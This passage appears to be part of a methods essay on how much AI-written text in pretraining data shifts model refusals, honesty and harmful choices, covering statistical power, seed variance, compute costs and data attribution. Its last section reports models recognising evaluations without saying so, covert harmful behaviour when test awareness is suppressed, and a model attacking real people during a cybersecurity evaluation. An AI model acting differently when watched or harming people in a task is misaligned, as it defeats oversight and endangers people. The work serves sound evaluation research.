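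All the models then go through identical post-training, and the developer tests their capability, honesty, calibration and refusals after every stage, because a test after one stage can miss a difference that appears at the next. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, gave copies of a 1-billion-parameter model different text for the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, a copy that had ended on safety text refused harmful requests about as often as one that had ended on web text. Identical preference training (DPO) then cut refusals by 24 points in the safety-text copy and 32 points in the web-text copy.

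### What one pair of models can show

The standard error of a rate p measured on n questions is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Tice and colleagues had 2,671 questions with matching documents and a baseline of 45% harmful choices, so the standard error of that baseline is about 1 point. If two models' answers are independent, the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, or 1.4 points. The true difference must be about 2.8 times this second standard error, or 3.8 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the 5% significance level.

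In that experiment, making text about badly behaved AI 1% of the corpus raised harmful choices by 6 points. If the effect were linear, a share below about 0.6% would have no detectable effect. Ordinary AI-written pages probably affect answers to these questions much less. If their effect per token were a tenth as large, the detection limit would be about 6% of the corpus.

Using the same questions for both models reduces noise, because only the questions on which they disagree contribute to the difference. Two independent models that each have a rate of 45% would disagree on about half of the questions. If they disagree on only 20%, the smallest detectable difference falls from 3.8 to about 2.4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing such question-level differences rather than comparing two averages. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that chance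 variation in a model's answers is typically a larger source of noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore reveal differences several times smaller.

Related questions have the opposite effect. Tice's questions came from articles, podcasts and similar sources, and a model may answer questions from the same source similarly. If each source supplied ten questions whose answers had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would nearly double and the 3.8 points would rise to 5.3.

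Small tests are much less precise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), the smallest shift that a set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points. Precision improves with the square root of the number of requests, so lowering the detection limit from 15 points to 5 would take nine times as many requests, or 315.

A result of "no significant difference" doesn't show that a share of AI-generated text is tolerable. Kaplan recommends also reporting the largest shift consistent with the data. If the measured difference is 1 point with a standard error of 1.4, the 90% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 3 points. The developer could rule out a 5-point shift but not a 3-point one.

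### Variation between training runs

These limits apply to two particular models. A comparison of two corpora also has to account for variation between random seeds, which set a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Asking more questions can't reduce this variation, because it only measures the same two models more precisely.

The best measurement of how much refusals vary between training runs comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on 25 corpora, using three seeds per corpus, then gave each model the same safety training with two further seeds. For each of the resulting 150 models, they measured how often it failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The corpus accounted for 49% of the variance in this rate, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training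 seed for 19%. A single model's rate typically differed from the average for its corpus by 3.4 points. Comparing two corpora using one model from each reversed their order in the full ranking 23% of the time.

The table applies this variation to the proposed experiment, assuming each run takes about 20,000 H100 hours, as Tice's did. (The H100 is a widely used AI chip.) The differences are between any two of the five shares.

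| Runs per share | Smallest detectable difference | H100 hours for five shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.6 points | 100,000 |
| 3 | 7.9 points | 300,000 |
| 8 | 4.8 points | 800,000 |
| 13 | 3.8 points | 1,300,000 |

Three runs per share would be unusually thorough for pretraining research, but still too few to reliably detect a 5-point change in refusals. Fitting a straight line through all 15 models would lower the smallest reliably detectable change between 0% and 10% only to about 7 points. It would be better to start with only the 0% and 10% shares. Seven runs of one and eight of the other would lower it to about 5 points for the same 300,000 hours. The developer would train models on the shares in between only if the first comparison found a shift.

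Giving every corpus the same seed would probably not help much. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with the same seed, small hardware and software differences still produced a distinct model. The correlation between the prompts that broke the repeated models and those that broke the original was 0.84, only slightly higher than the 0.81 with a new seed. Two post-trained copies of a single run had a correlation of 0.985.

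Average capability varies much less. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports benchmark averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), three versions of a model that differed in the last 10% of their training data had averages within 0.2 points of each other, though scores on single tasks differed by up to 1.7 points. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 training runs of small base models and found that training was mostly consistent, with a few outliers.

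Tice and colleagues could not afford to run several seeds, and they cite this kind of stability in their defence. But the evidence for it concerns base models and training dynamics, and refusals seem less stable. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two post-training seeds differed by up to 8 points in how often the model refused harmless requests. If the rate of harmful choices in Tice's models varied between runs as much as refusals did in Chang's, the standard error of a comparison would be 4.9 points, not much less than the 6-point rise.

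Testing many behaviours also produces false alarms. Four behaviours at four non-zero shares make 16 comparisons with the 0% corpus. If the comparisons were independent and no behaviour had changed, there would still be a 56% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The developer should therefore choose the main comparison in advance.

### Rare behaviours

A test for a rare behaviour may find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A model with no failures in 1,000 trials could therefore still have a failure rate of 0.3%. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% with the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

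Comparing two rare rates takes even more data. To detect a doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power, the developer would need about 23,500 trials for each model. A thousand answers to the same ten questions are not a thousand independent trials, because all ten questions might miss the situation that triggers the behaviour.

The rule also applies to training runs, but the approximation is poor when there are only a few. If three runs with a 10% share of AI-generated text all behave well, then by the exact formula up to 63% of such runs could still behave badly.

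### Cheaper substitutes

Three hundred thousand H100 hours is 12.5 days on 1,000 chips. A leading AI company could easily afford that, but few academic groups could. Running the random-token control and the unmatched corpus three times each would add 120,000 hours. Tice and colleagues describe their 6.9-billion-parameter models as too weak for realistic tests with long documents and tools, so a convincing test of honesty would probably also need larger models.

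The most obvious way to save compute is to train smaller models. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens needs about a thirty-eighth as much as one of Tice's. Sixty-five such runs, enough for 13 at each of five shares, would take about 34,000 hours. The developer would then have to extrapolate to larger models, but experiments by Halder and colleagues suggest that the relationship between contamination and damage changes with model size. Small runs could also miss rare habits that depend on the number of examples.

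Researchers can also add the synthetic text late, to copies of an existing base model. Lu and colleagues changed only 500 million tokens, less than a thousandth of what one of Tice's runs uses. All the copies share one pretraining run, which removes much of the variation between seeds, but the result may not hold for other runs. On two of three tests, the copy that ended on synthetic educational text kept more of its refusals through DPO than the copy that ended on web text. There was little difference on the third.

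Adding text late in training tends to exaggerate its effect. Safety text protected refusals much better when it came last than when 500 million tokens of web text followed it. The effect also shrank with more earlier training, from 9.1 points when the added text equalled about 1% of that training to 3.0 at 0.1% and about 0.5 at 0.0125%. These figures don't translate directly into contamination shares for text spread through a whole corpus.

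A developer could also run several experiments in one training run. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) made ten unrelated changes during a single run, altering 1.8% of the training tokens, and reproduced the results of five earlier studies. A corpus has only one overall synthetic share, but a developer could vary the share by topic, for example with none in gardening and 10% in car repair. Comparing topics within one model would avoid the variation between runs. This could work for false claims or hedging, but it would work badly for refusals, because a habit learned in one topic may spread to the others. Bordt and Pawelczyk found negligible interactions between their ten changes, but they chose those changes to affect separate behaviours.

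### Estimating the effect without retraining

Data attribution methods try to estimate which training documents produced a behaviour without training another model. Many use influence functions, the tool from robust statistics that predicts the effect of a tiny amount of contamination. For a document d and a test question q, the score is

∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

where L is the loss, ∇ its gradient and H a matrix describing the curvature of the training loss. A high score means that training on d should make the answer to q more likely. Adding up the scores of all AI-written pages would then estimate their joint effect.

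That sum is unreliable when many pages have similar effects on the model. If a million pages contain a stock phrase, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a score near zero, even though removing all of them could stop the model from using it. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that the standard method misses such interactions because it is a linear approximation. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that the error can be large for big, coherent groups, though the estimates can still be useful.

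Tests of data attribution, which estimates how training documents affect a model, have been discouraging. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) retrained 50-million-parameter models on different subsets of a corpus and compared the results with predictions. Two standard methods had average correlations of only 0.12 and 0.17 with the results, while the paper's own method, which accounts for overlap between documents, reached 0.36. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) taught models invented facts and tried to trace each one to its source. A common method found the source about 90% of the time when one document stated the fact, but fewer than 10% of the sources when 50 documents did. Changes to the scoring improved such results greatly, but a habit spread over hundreds of millions of web pages is much harder to trace than a fact stated in 50 documents.

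Attribution works better for narrow effects. In *DATE-LM* (2025), removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject and retraining made models repeat planted false facts less often. Attribution could help explain a shift that the main experiment has already found, for instance by identifying the kind of page responsible. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that attribution's added value is explanation.

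### Tests that hide a shift

The measured threshold can depend on how the model is run, such as whether reasoning is on or off. Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, then tested whether it would turn down chances to extend its own resources or access. With reasoning off, the share of acceptable answers fell by 5 percentage points when 25% of the advice was harmful, and by 30 points at 75%. With reasoning on, the share didn't detectably change up to 75%, but fell by 9 points at 90%. If the threshold is the percentage of harmful advice that causes a 5-point drop, the same models had a threshold of around 25% with reasoning off and between 75% and 90% with it on.

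Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Checking a model's answers for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases where it recognises a test.

The resulting error can go in either direction, as *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour. But a model that thinks every situation is simulated may also take more harmful actions. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a cybersecurity evaluation.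 In simulated repeats, the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

Tests could understate the effect of synthetic text if the model recognises them as tests. Suppose a 10% share of synthetic text in the pretraining data raises harmful choices by 10 percentage points in ordinary use but has no effect when the model recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of the test questions, the measured rise is only 2 points.

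Synthetic text could also change how often models recognise tests, perhaps because it includes many chats and discussions of AI. If recognition rose from 40% to 60% of questions, and recognising a test made a harmful choice 20 points less likely, the measured rate of harmful choices would fall by 4 points even if behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same. The developer should therefore measure recognition at every share of synthetic text, and include some prompts from real conversations. Kaplan found that the questions that looked most like tests did not show smaller shifts. That is mildly reassuring for small models, but larger ones are generally better at recognising tests.
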